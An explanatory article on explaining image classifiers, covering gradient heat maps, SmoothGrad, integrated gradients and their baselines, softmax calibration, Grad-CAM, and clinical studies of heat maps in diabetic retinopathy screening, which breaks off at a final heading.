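# Explaining image classifiers: heat maps, per-image surrogate models and attribution-based confidence

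## How an image classifier reaches a label, and what can be explained afterwards

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "sports car" or "golden retriever". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, on labelled examples until the answers are mostly right. The standard collection of examples, ImageNet, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The trained classifier returns a label and some numbers, but no reason for the label. Nobody can find the reason by inspecting the weights, because there are usually tens of millions of them and hardly any means anything by itself.

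A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision, produced after training and without changing the model. Following one photograph through a network helps show what there is to explain.

### From pixels to a label

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the convolutional network ResNet. Its 50-layer version receives a photograph, such as one of a red car on a highway, as a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers in total. The program first subtracts from each number the average value at that position in the training images.

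The first layer holds 64 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here seven pixels wide, that slides across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The sums, arranged by position, form a feature map, which records how strongly one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, is present at each place. These filters move two pixels at a time, so their maps measure 112 by 112. Pooling then shrinks the maps to 56 by 56 by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. Later layers apply filters to feature maps instead of pixels and so respond to patterns of patterns. Between layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero, a step known as ReLU. The maps get smaller and more numerous until there are 2,048 of them, each only 7 by 7. No one specifies what each of these maps responds to, so one might respond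 to wheels or to something that has no name.

The network now averages each of the 2,048 maps down to a single number. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step, global average pooling, and it throws position away: what remains is how much of each pattern the photograph contains, with no trace of where. A last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of these averages, one for each category. They are the class scores, or logits. A function called softmax turns the scores S into probabilities P that add up to one:

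P(c) = exp S(c) / [exp S(1) + exp S(2) + … + exp S(1000)]

In a simplified example with only three labels, "sports car" scores 10, "convertible" 8 and "truck" 5. Softmax converts these scores to about 88%, 12% and under 1%. Doubling all three scores keeps their order and adds no evidence, but it raises "sports car" to 98%. This happens because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, and its exponential magnifies them.

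The other common design is the vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into patches 16 pixels wide, 196 of them for our photograph, and treated each patch as a language model treats a word, or token. The network converts every patch into a list of numbers, adds numbers that encode its position, and puts an extra "classification token" at the front. In each layer, self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the others, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. A patch of sky can therefore affect a patch of tyre in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbours. The class scores come from the final state of the classification token. Transformers have to learn the importance of neighbourhood, which is built into convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found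 that their transformer trailed ResNets of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone, but reached 88.55% accuracy after training on some 300 million images. Transformers have no last stack of convolutional feature maps to draw over the photograph as an explanation, so researchers turned to the attention weights instead. However, Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, a survey of the field, report that these weights can be misleading on their own.

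### The gradient of a class score

In both designs, each class score is a function of the 150,528 input numbers, so we can calculate how the score responds to a change in any of them. The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel's value changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same. If raising the value by 0.01 raises the "sports car" score by 0.002, the gradient is 0.2.

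Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a case where the meaning is plain. If the score were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but very close to one particular image I₀ it behaves almost like one:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

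Large entries of w mark the pixels where a small change moves the score the most. Backpropagation, which is also used to adjust weights in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass. In related work on generating a typical image for a class, Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score instead of the probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The same reasoning applies to heat maps.

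The gradient is a local measure of how small changes to the pixels affect the classifier's output. This may have little to do with how the output would change if the car were removed from the image.

### Three questions about one label

When a classifier labels a photograph "sports car", a user might want to know which parts of the picture led to that label. Heat maps, also called saliency maps, address this question by colouring each pixel or region of the photograph according to its attribution, a number for its share in the class score. The simplest way to get attributions is from the gradient.

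Another way to explain a label is to find a simple rule that approximates the network on images similar to the photograph. A program makes many altered copies of the photograph, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a surrogate model, usually a linear one, to the results. LIME works this way, as do some methods based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

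The remaining question is whether to rely on the prediction. Attribution-based confidence (ABC) addresses this by altering copies of the image, where features with high attribution are the most likely to change, and counting how many copies keep the label.

These methods also differ in the access and computing time they require. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, point out that computing gradients requires access to the network's weights, while a method that alters the input only has to run the network, though it may have to run it many times. One careful early method of the second kind took an average of 70 minutes per explanation on a graphics processor.

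### Faithful and plausible

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives an example much like the red car. For a car classifier, the body of the car is a valid cue and a highway in the background is a spurious one. Ordinary training rewards correct labels however the network arrives at them, so the network can use the highway alone. If the cars in the test set are mostly on roads too, test accuracy also stays high. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object is called a shortcut.

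Suppose our network has learned the shortcut. A faithful explanation, one that matches what the model used, will highlight the asphalt and not the car. Most people who saw that heat map would conclude that the heat-map software was broken. They would find a map that highlighted the car plausible, even though it would not be faithful to what the network used.

This distinction undermines the pointing game, an easy test of heat maps that Nguyen and colleagues list among the usual measures. A map scores a hit if its hottest pixel falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The faithful map of the highway network would score a miss. A hit is good evidence of faithfulness only if we already know that the network uses the object, which is normally what we want to find out.

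### Why no pixel can simply be removed

A simple way to test whether the network needs the car is to remove it and see how the score changes. The first layer requires all 150,528 numbers, so something must replace the removed pixels. This replacement, meant to represent missing content, is called the baseline. People have used black, grey, the mean colour and a blurred copy of the image.

None of these replacements is neutral. With a black baseline and a black car, the replacement changes nothing, so the car's pixels receive no credit even if the decision depends entirely on them. He and colleagues subtract the average image first, so a programmer who writes zeros into their network's input inserts the average colour, not black. A grey square pasted over the car adds four sharp edges and a flat patch rarely seen in photographs, so a fall in the score combines the effect of losing the car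 with the network's response to the square. Abhishek and Kamath conclude more generally that such results hold for the particular pixels changed and the particular change made, and may not apply to others.

Measuring how much of the score a pixel supplied requires a baseline image for comparison. Integrated gradients, an extension of the plain gradient, take this baseline as an explicit input. In methods that blank out regions, the choice of filling determines the baseline. The plain gradient needs no separate baseline because it addresses a narrower question, comparing the photograph only with nearly identical copies.

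### Why a high probability may come with a wrong label

The probability that softmax assigns to a label can be a misleading guide to whether the prediction deserves trust. The probabilities must add up to one over the fixed list of labels, so they are divided among those labels even when the photograph shows something not on the list. The exponential also turns modest gaps between scores into near-certainty, as in the example above with doubled scores.

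Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how much softmax probability small networks of the time gave their chosen label when it was wrong. The average was 86% for handwritten digits, 80% for a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and 66% for a similar set with a hundred. The digit classifier gave random noise an average of 91%. Correct predictions still tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, so the softmax probability can rank predictions well even when it is badly off as an estimate of the chance of being right. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here a correct prediction) above a random negative one (an error); 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The softmax probability reached 0.97, 0.93 and 0.87 on the three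 sets.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made at 80% confidence are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted predictions into bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. They found that the larger networks of the day were overconfident, and suggested that this was partly because a network that already labels nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. They recommended temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant before softmax. This lowers an overconfident network's confidence without changing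 any labels.

Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older and newer networks on ImageNet and found the newer ones *under*confident on familiar images. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016. When the images became noisier or less familiar, the older networks grew extremely overconfident. The newer ones remained better calibrated, but on severely corrupted images temperature scaling sometimes made calibration worse. The ImageNet pattern did not carry over to four medical datasets, so it seems unsafe to assume that a model is overconfident or underconfident without checking it on the images at hand. Even perfect calibration describes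 only groups of predictions, so if 20 of 100 predictions are wrong, it cannot identify which ones.

A theoretical result bears on a model's confidence in images unlike those it was trained on, called out-of-distribution images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by a large enough number brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. Such a network is made up of finitely many linear pieces. Far enough out in any direction, the input stays in one piece and the gaps between scores grow in proportion to the distance. Softmax converts these growing gaps into confidence that approaches 100%. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, but it shows that nothing in the network's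 design makes confidence depend on how similar an input is to the training data.

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered to make the model mislabel it, often by changes too small to notice. In the best-known case, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a panda becomes a "gibbon". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* how many small changes can add up to a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by ε·m·n. For our photograph, shifting every number by one brightness step out of 255 moves the score by about 590 times the average weight. Attackers can find the harmful direction from the gradient, which is also used to make the simplest heat maps. On handwritten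 digits, with larger shifts of a quarter of the brightness range, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images at an average confidence of 97.6%.

Training a classifier on adversarial examples makes it more resistant to attack but less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 30 ImageNet classifiers hardened in this way. They average 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under a standard attack, while the best ordinary model reaches 91.0% on clean images. Part of that gap comes from weaker architectures; against ordinary models of the same design, the loss is about 8.5 points. Hardened models also categorise images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of hardened classifiers disagreed and showed them to 60 people. Those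 classifiers' low agreement with people is partly built in, since two models that disagree about an image cannot both match the same person. However, 17 other hardened models that were not used to make the images agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A faithful heat map of a hardened network may therefore still look wrong to the person reading it.

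## Retinal photographs: pixel gradients and integrated gradients

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors screen for it by checking photographs of the retina for tiny bulges in the vessels (microaneurysms), bleeding and fatty deposits. They grade each eye as having no, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease. Proliferative disease, in which fragile new vessels grow, can cause sight loss. Sayres and Krause (2018), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, describe a Google neural network that gives a probability for each of the five grades. They compared its grades with those of a panel of retina specialists, who debated every disputed photograph until they agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the panel, the network scored 0.84, general ophthalmologists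 0.80 to 0.84 and individual retina specialists 0.82 to 0.91.

When a network grades a retinal photograph "moderate" but the photograph looks healthy to the doctor, the doctor has to work out whether the network has detected a lesion or made a mistake. A heat map might help by marking the lesion. Google's researchers made such maps with integrated gradients, which fixes one of the two main faults of the plain gradient map, and tested whether doctors graded better with the maps.

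### The plain gradient map

To turn the gradient into a picture, Simonyan and colleagues took the three gradients at each pixel, one per colour, dropped their signs and drew the largest as the pixel's brightness. In a 2013 contest, they used the brightest pixels of each map to start a colour-based outline of the object, then drew a box around that outline. With five guesses per photograph, they failed on 46.4% of the test set. The winner failed on 29.9%, but had trained on hand-drawn boxes, whereas Simonyan and colleagues' network had learned only from labels. Their maps evidently contained some information about where objects were, though the colour outlining also contributed to the result.

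Abhishek and Kamath point out that without the signs, the map no longer separates pixels that would raise the score if they were brighter from pixels that would lower it. But the signs are hard to interpret anyway. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background would get negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball".

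Noise is the more visible of the two faults. Gradient maps tend to look speckled, with bright dots far from the object. Smilkov and colleagues moved a photograph such a short way in a random direction that the first and last images looked identical and the network labelled every image in between correctly. Even so, the gradient for a single pixel swung sharply along the way. Such swings are expected, because the gradient jumps whenever the image crosses from one linear piece of a ReLU network to the next. The gradient at the original photograph therefore depends partly on which linear piece the photograph happens to fall in.

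Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the map over noisy copies of the photograph:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

Here M is the plain gradient map and each ε is a fresh sample of random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for 200 photographs and found the smoothed ones consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients.

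That is a judgement of plausibility, because they had no independent record of which pixels the network used and checked by eye whether the highlights fell on the object. They also acknowledge that the speckle may be accurate, since scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision. If so, SmoothGrad removes part of the explanation.

The method also adds some noise, because adding a random amount to a nearly black or nearly white pixel can push it outside the range of values a photograph can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measured this effect by the share of sampled values that fall out of range, which reached 12.62%, and found some degree of the effect in almost every SmoothGrad map. The version that Mucsányi and colleagues describe keeps every copy within the valid range.

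The other fault, saturation, is harder to see. A class score often stops rising once the evidence is strong enough. If a retina shows extensive bleeding, slightly changing the colour of one haemorrhage may leave the score unchanged. The gradient for those pixels is then close to zero, even if the bleeding is the only reason for the grade.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a network that has a single input:

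F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

We can think of x as the amount of bleeding. F rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the plain gradient map assigns no importance to the network's only input. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never moves x from 2 to below 1, where the curve slopes. A surrogate model would fail in the same way if all its altered copies stayed on the flat part.

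### Adding up gradients along a path

The solution of Sundararajan and colleagues is to start from a baseline image x′, in which the evidence is absent, and turn it gradually into the photograph x, adding up the gradients on the way. The images along the path are x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. If the baseline is black, these are copies of the photograph at every brightness from nothing to full. The integrated gradient for input number i is

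IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients multiplies the total change in the input by the average gradient along the path. In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the path runs through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 until the input reaches 1, at α = ½, and 0 after that, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the change in the input, 2 − 0, gives an attribution of 1, so the bleeding now gets credit for the whole score.

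Attributions from this method always add up to the change in the score between baseline and image, a property called completeness:

IG₁(x) + IG₂(x) + … + IGₙ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof uses g(α), the score at point α of the path. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum, over all inputs, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient for input i at that point. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the sum term by term gives the integrated gradients, so they add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that plain gradients lack. If the probability of "moderate" were 0.90 for a photograph and 0.02 for the black image, the attributions would sum to 0.88, with some positive and some negative.

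A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and completeness shows whether there are enough of them. With five steps in the example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Only the first two have a gradient of 1, so the attribution is 0.8, short of the true change of 1. With 25 steps it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that for real networks, 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%.

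*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) found that, along this path, a large ImageNet network's score for the correct class rose steeply while α was still small and then barely moved. Integrated gradients capture that early rise, which the plain gradient misses. But most of the attribution therefore comes from very dim copies of the photograph, which are unlike most of the images the network was trained on.

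### What the axioms leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms because they could not devise an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. One axiom, which rules out the failure in the example, says that if the image and baseline differ in a single input and get different scores, that input must receive a nonzero attribution. Another requires the same attributions for any two networks that give the same outputs for all inputs, even if they compute those outputs differently. Plain gradients violate the first axiom, and several other methods of the time violated one or the other.

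Integrating gradients along any path from a baseline to an image gives complete attributions. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the network. This result is weaker than it may sound, because each proof of this kind fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, as the review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes. Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms but give different attributions.

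Completeness also holds for every baseline, including a badly chosen one, so the axioms do not help in choosing a baseline. The choice of baseline is probably the most consequential one in applying the method to photographs.

### The trouble with black

Integrated gradients also have the problem of the black car on a black baseline. Every black pixel gets zero attribution because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map for a correctly labelled killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other constant colour gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour instead.

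Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black baseline for object recognition because a black image contains no objects and gets a score near zero. Whether black suits a medical image depends on the disease. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejected it for skin cancer because melanomas are often dark. Black is the usual choice for retinal photographs, and Google's researchers used it too, but it isn't neutral there either. A dark red haemorrhage is closer to black than a pale yellow deposit is, so it gets less attribution for the same average gradient.

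The baseline also affects how to read the retinal map that Sundararajan and colleagues published. The attributions were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, positive around the edges and negative inside. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion. With a black baseline, though, a negative attribution means that raising the pixel from black to its actual brightness lowered the score on average. A network that responds to dark spots on a lighter retina would also produce this pattern around a haemorrhage, because brightening the inside weakens the spot and brightening the surroundings strengthens it. The map alone doesn't show which reading is correct, and a doctor who took the negative colour to mean "evidence against disease" could be badly misled.

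The alternatives to black have problems of their own:

- **The most distant image.** Each pixel moves as far as possible from its actual value, so no pixel matches the baseline. But the result still contains much of the original picture and hardly represents missing information.
- **A blurred copy.** This is closer to what people mean by missing detail. Smooth areas barely change under blurring, though, so they get little credit.
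- **Random noise.** Some pixels of the noise will match the photograph by chance and drop out of the map. Averaging over many noise images reduces this effect.

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced expected gradients, which average over baselines drawn from the dataset so that no colour is unimportant by definition. For a retinal photograph, the attributions would then divide up the difference between that eye's score and the average score of other eyes. This may be closer to what a doctor wants to know than a comparison with a black image.

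### Ten doctors and three conditions

Google's researchers tested the maps with doctors in a study that Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) summarise in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (the journal lists Rory Sayres as first author). According to Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019), the readers were five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one doctor who had just finished retina training. They read 1,796 photographs from a screening programme, about 70% of which showed no retinopathy. Three retina specialists had settled the correct grades.

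Each doctor read each photograph under one of three conditions: with no help, with a bar chart of the network's probabilities for the five grades, or with both the bar chart and a heat map made with integrated gradients. This design separates the effect of the heat map from that of the network's probabilities, which many demonstrations of heat maps do not separate.

For eyes with retinopathy, doctors chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the network's grades, and 61.5% with both the grades and a heat map. The network alone was right 57.5% of the time. These figures come from Google's summary, which covers nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. The doctors' averages each have a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

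Ophthalmology 360's *Algorithm Appears to Aid Diabetic Retinopathy Accuracy* reports that adding the heat map reduced accuracy on eyes without retinopathy. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review, also notes a loss for these patients. Since most people in a screening programme have healthy eyes, even a small loss can affect many of them.

Ophthalmology Times reports that the doctors caught 79.4% of moderate disease cases without help, 87.5% with grades and 88.7% with both grades and the heat map. They correctly cleared 96.6%, 96.1% and 95.5% of the other eyes. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, doctors shown the grades would catch about eight more cases and raise four or five more false alarms. Adding the heat map would catch about one more case and cause about five more false alarms. Missing a case is usually worse than a false alarm, so adding the heat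 map may still be worthwhile, but the trade-off is much less favorable than for showing the grades.

Taly and colleagues concluded that for most photographs the heat map was no more effective than the grades alone. It did help with diseased eyes where the network was unsure, poor-quality photographs, and proliferative disease with signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from earlier laser treatment. In these cases a doctor might well not know where to look.

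In two examples from Sayres and Krause, more doctors identified the disease when they saw the network's probabilities, without a heat map, than when they worked unaided. Two of three unaided doctors missed the proliferative disease in one eye, while all three who saw the network's grades caught it. In another eye, with moderate disease, two of three unaided doctors found nothing. The network also gave "no retinopathy" the highest probability, but it gave some probability to "moderate", and all three doctors who saw the bar chart of these probabilities answered correctly.

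A map may hurt doctors' readings of healthy eyes because it is never blank. Even when the network is confident that an eye is healthy, the attributions for that grade must still add up to the change in the score. If the software also scales the colours to each map's hottest pixels, faint evidence can look as vivid as strong evidence. A doctor who sees a coloured patch may then mistake harmless variation for a lesion. The study did not test this explanation.

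The study also did not include a sham map, such as one computed for another eye. Doctors took longer with each added form of help, although they sped up with practice, and some of the benefit on diseased eyes may have come from looking longer. The results show that these maps changed what doctors did, mostly for the better when disease was present, but not that the maps were faithful to the network.

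At least one screening system has adjusted its display in response. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes NaIA-RD, which computes integrated gradients in 20 steps, groups the high-attribution pixels into clusters and circles them. It does so only when the network predicts retinopathy. This rule is meant to limit the extra reading time that the Google study found, and it should also avoid many of the unnecessary marks on healthy eyes.

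### A newer study with built-in explanations

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, repeated the three-way comparison with a different kind of explanation. Their network scores overlapping patches of the retinal photograph, each 33 pixels wide, and averages the scores to reach its answer. The map of patch scores is therefore a step in the computation rather than a post-hoc explanation. Doctors saw up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence for disease.

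Six ophthalmologists, three of them also authors of the paper, judged whether eyes had any retinopathy at all. Each condition used 60 photographs, divided equally between healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was right on exactly 75% of them. The doctors' accuracy was as follows:

| Photographs | No help | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
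|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |

The prediction again accounts for most of the improvement. The boxes seem to help with mild disease and to make performance slightly worse on healthy eyes, much as in the Google study, but neither difference from the prediction alone was statistically significant (p = 0.13 and p = 0.86). With six readers, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Djoumessi and colleagues describe the explanations as most effective for difficult decisions, but they base this on a comparison with unaided doctors, who saw neither the boxes nor the prediction, so the benefit may have come from the prediction.

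The effect on speed was clearer. Doctors took 15.2 seconds per photograph without help, 15.9 with the prediction and 11.7 with the boxes. In Google's study, by contrast, heat maps had slowed readers down. A few boxes may be quicker to check than scattered coloured pixels. If the doctors went through the conditions in the order listed, practice could also explain some of the gain.

The same researchers compared their boxes with boxes drawn from post-hoc maps of an ordinary ResNet. About 94% of their own boxes contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked, compared with 66% for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Integrated gradients were also much less precise than the researchers' method. This is a disadvantage for a doctor searching for lesions. However, the comparison does not show which maps are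 more faithful, because they describe two different networks, and the ResNet may partly rely on something other than the marked lesions.

In a more recent study, *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, 21 specialists rated heat maps for cross-sectional scans of the retina. They used a five-point scale to judge how well the highlighted regions agreed with the network's diagnosis. The paper cautions that such ratings reflect clinical plausibility rather than how the model works. The ratings also do not show whether any of the maps would help a doctor reach the right diagnosis.

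## Doctors and nurses: class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Integrated gradients divide a score among individual pixels, which suits tiny lesions but often produces a scatter of dots. Class activation maps divide the score among larger regions. They use the network's last feature maps, which respond to whole patterns such as a face or a stethoscope. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used version and applied it to a classifier that confused doctors with nurses.

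They started from VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on the top 250 results for each profession from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but classified only 82% of the test set correctly. Its heat maps highlighted faces and hair, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

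A rule based on gender alone would be right for 85.5% of such images, the average of the two percentages. Only about 55 female doctors and fewer than 20 male nurses in the training set would be exceptions. Selvaraju and colleagues added more of both, kept the number of images per profession the same, and trained the network again. The retrained network classified 90% of a more balanced test set correctly. In their published examples, the new maps highlight white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

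The maps marked the head, but the researchers needed the pattern of errors to infer that the network used gender. The higher accuracy after retraining supports that inference, though they don't report how many test images they used or whether both accuracy figures come from the same test set. The network probably used other cues too. If men and women were equally common among the doctors and nurses in the test set, a rule based on gender alone would have scored 50%, not 82%. The maps gave the researchers a reason to count the men and women in the search results, though a count would have exposed the imbalance without any heat map.

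### Swapping the order of two sums

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the class activation map, or CAM. CAM applies to networks that, like ResNet, average each of their last feature maps and compute each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Both steps are linear, so we can swap their order. If we take the weighted sum of the feature maps before averaging, we get a map of how much each location contributes to the class score.

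Suppose a network has only two feature maps in its last layer, each 2 by 2. The first responds to stethoscopes and the second to long hair:

A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]]

The weights for "doctor" are 1 and −1, so in this network long hair lowers the score for "doctor". The averages of the two maps are 1 and 0.5, and the weighted sum is 1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Adding a constant for the class, called the bias, gives the class score.

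To get the class activation map, we multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results position by position:

M = 1 × A₁ − 1 × A₂ = [[4, 0], [0, −2]]

The entries sum to 2, and dividing by the four positions gives 0.5 again. The same holds for any network with this ending. If the feature maps have H rows and W columns, S is the class score and b is the bias, then

sum of all entries of M = H · W · (S − b)

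Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude from this identity that the map is a spatial rearrangement of the class score, not an independent measurement of the decision. A confident mistake has a high score, so its map must contain plenty of positive evidence. The map does add the location of that evidence, which was the useful part in the doctors and nurses example.

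Most software replaces the negative entries with zero before drawing the map. In the example this leaves [[4, 0], [0, 0]], a map of the stethoscope alone. Its entries average 1, twice the true value of S − b, and it no longer shows the evidence against "doctor". Someone checking this network for gender bias would see only a sensible medical cue. The map for "nurse" might reveal the problem if long hair has a positive weight for that class. Subtracting one unclipped map from the other would be better still, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores.

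### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Many networks of the time passed their last feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, instead of averaging them. These networks therefore had no single weight per feature map to use. Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with averaging and retrained the networks. This raised VGG-16's error rate on ImageNet from 31.2% to 33.4%, and that of AlexNet, an older network, from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error rate to 44.9%. Also, because the altered network is a different network, its map does not explain the original's decisions.

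Grad-CAM leaves the network as it is and gets the weights from gradients:

1. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its score, before softmax, with respect to every number in the last convolutional feature maps.
2. Average the gradients within each feature map, also called a channel. The average is that channel's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, position by position.
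4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph and draw it as colours.

In the 2 by 2 example, averaging divides every entry by four, so the gradient is ¼ throughout the first channel and −¼ throughout the second. Before the fourth step, the Grad-CAM map is [[1, 0], [0, −0.5]], which is the class activation map divided by four. Since software scales the colours to the largest value, the two pictures are identical. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs with a network that ends in averaging. After they multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the number of positions, the two maps agreed to within 0.00002, and the peak value was about 31.

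In networks with other endings, the gradient can vary from place to place within a channel, and averaging it can produce a false map, as Draelos and Carin (2020) showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. For example, if a network has one channel with the values [[4, 0], [0, 2]] and a single fully connected layer with the weights [[1, 1], [1, −1]], the bottom-right corner lowers the score by 2. But the average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and colours that corner as evidence for the label.

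Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each entry by its own gradient. Here it gives [[4, 0], [0, −2]], whose entries sum to 2, the class score minus the bias. They proved that this equality always holds at the last convolutional layer if only one fully connected layer follows. For networks that end in averaging, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM all give the same picture. In experiments on photographs, Grad-CAM's highlights were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's.

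The doctor-and-nurse experiment used VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, so neither the identity nor Draelos and Carin's guarantee applies. The highlighted faces are therefore weaker evidence than a class activation map would have been, and the conclusion depends more on the errors and the retraining.

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values partly because this helped to locate objects. When they drew boxes from the maps, 59.65% of their first guesses were wrong with negative values removed, compared with 74.98% when they were kept. This is a good reason to remove them when the aim is to find the object, but it calls for caution when explaining a decision, because the test, like the pointing game, doesn't measure faithfulness. They also suggested reversing the sign of the gradients to map the regions that count against the label.

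Because the colours are scaled, a Grad-CAM map can also look convincing for a label to which the network assigns almost no probability. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial examples.

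### Coarse maps and finer ones

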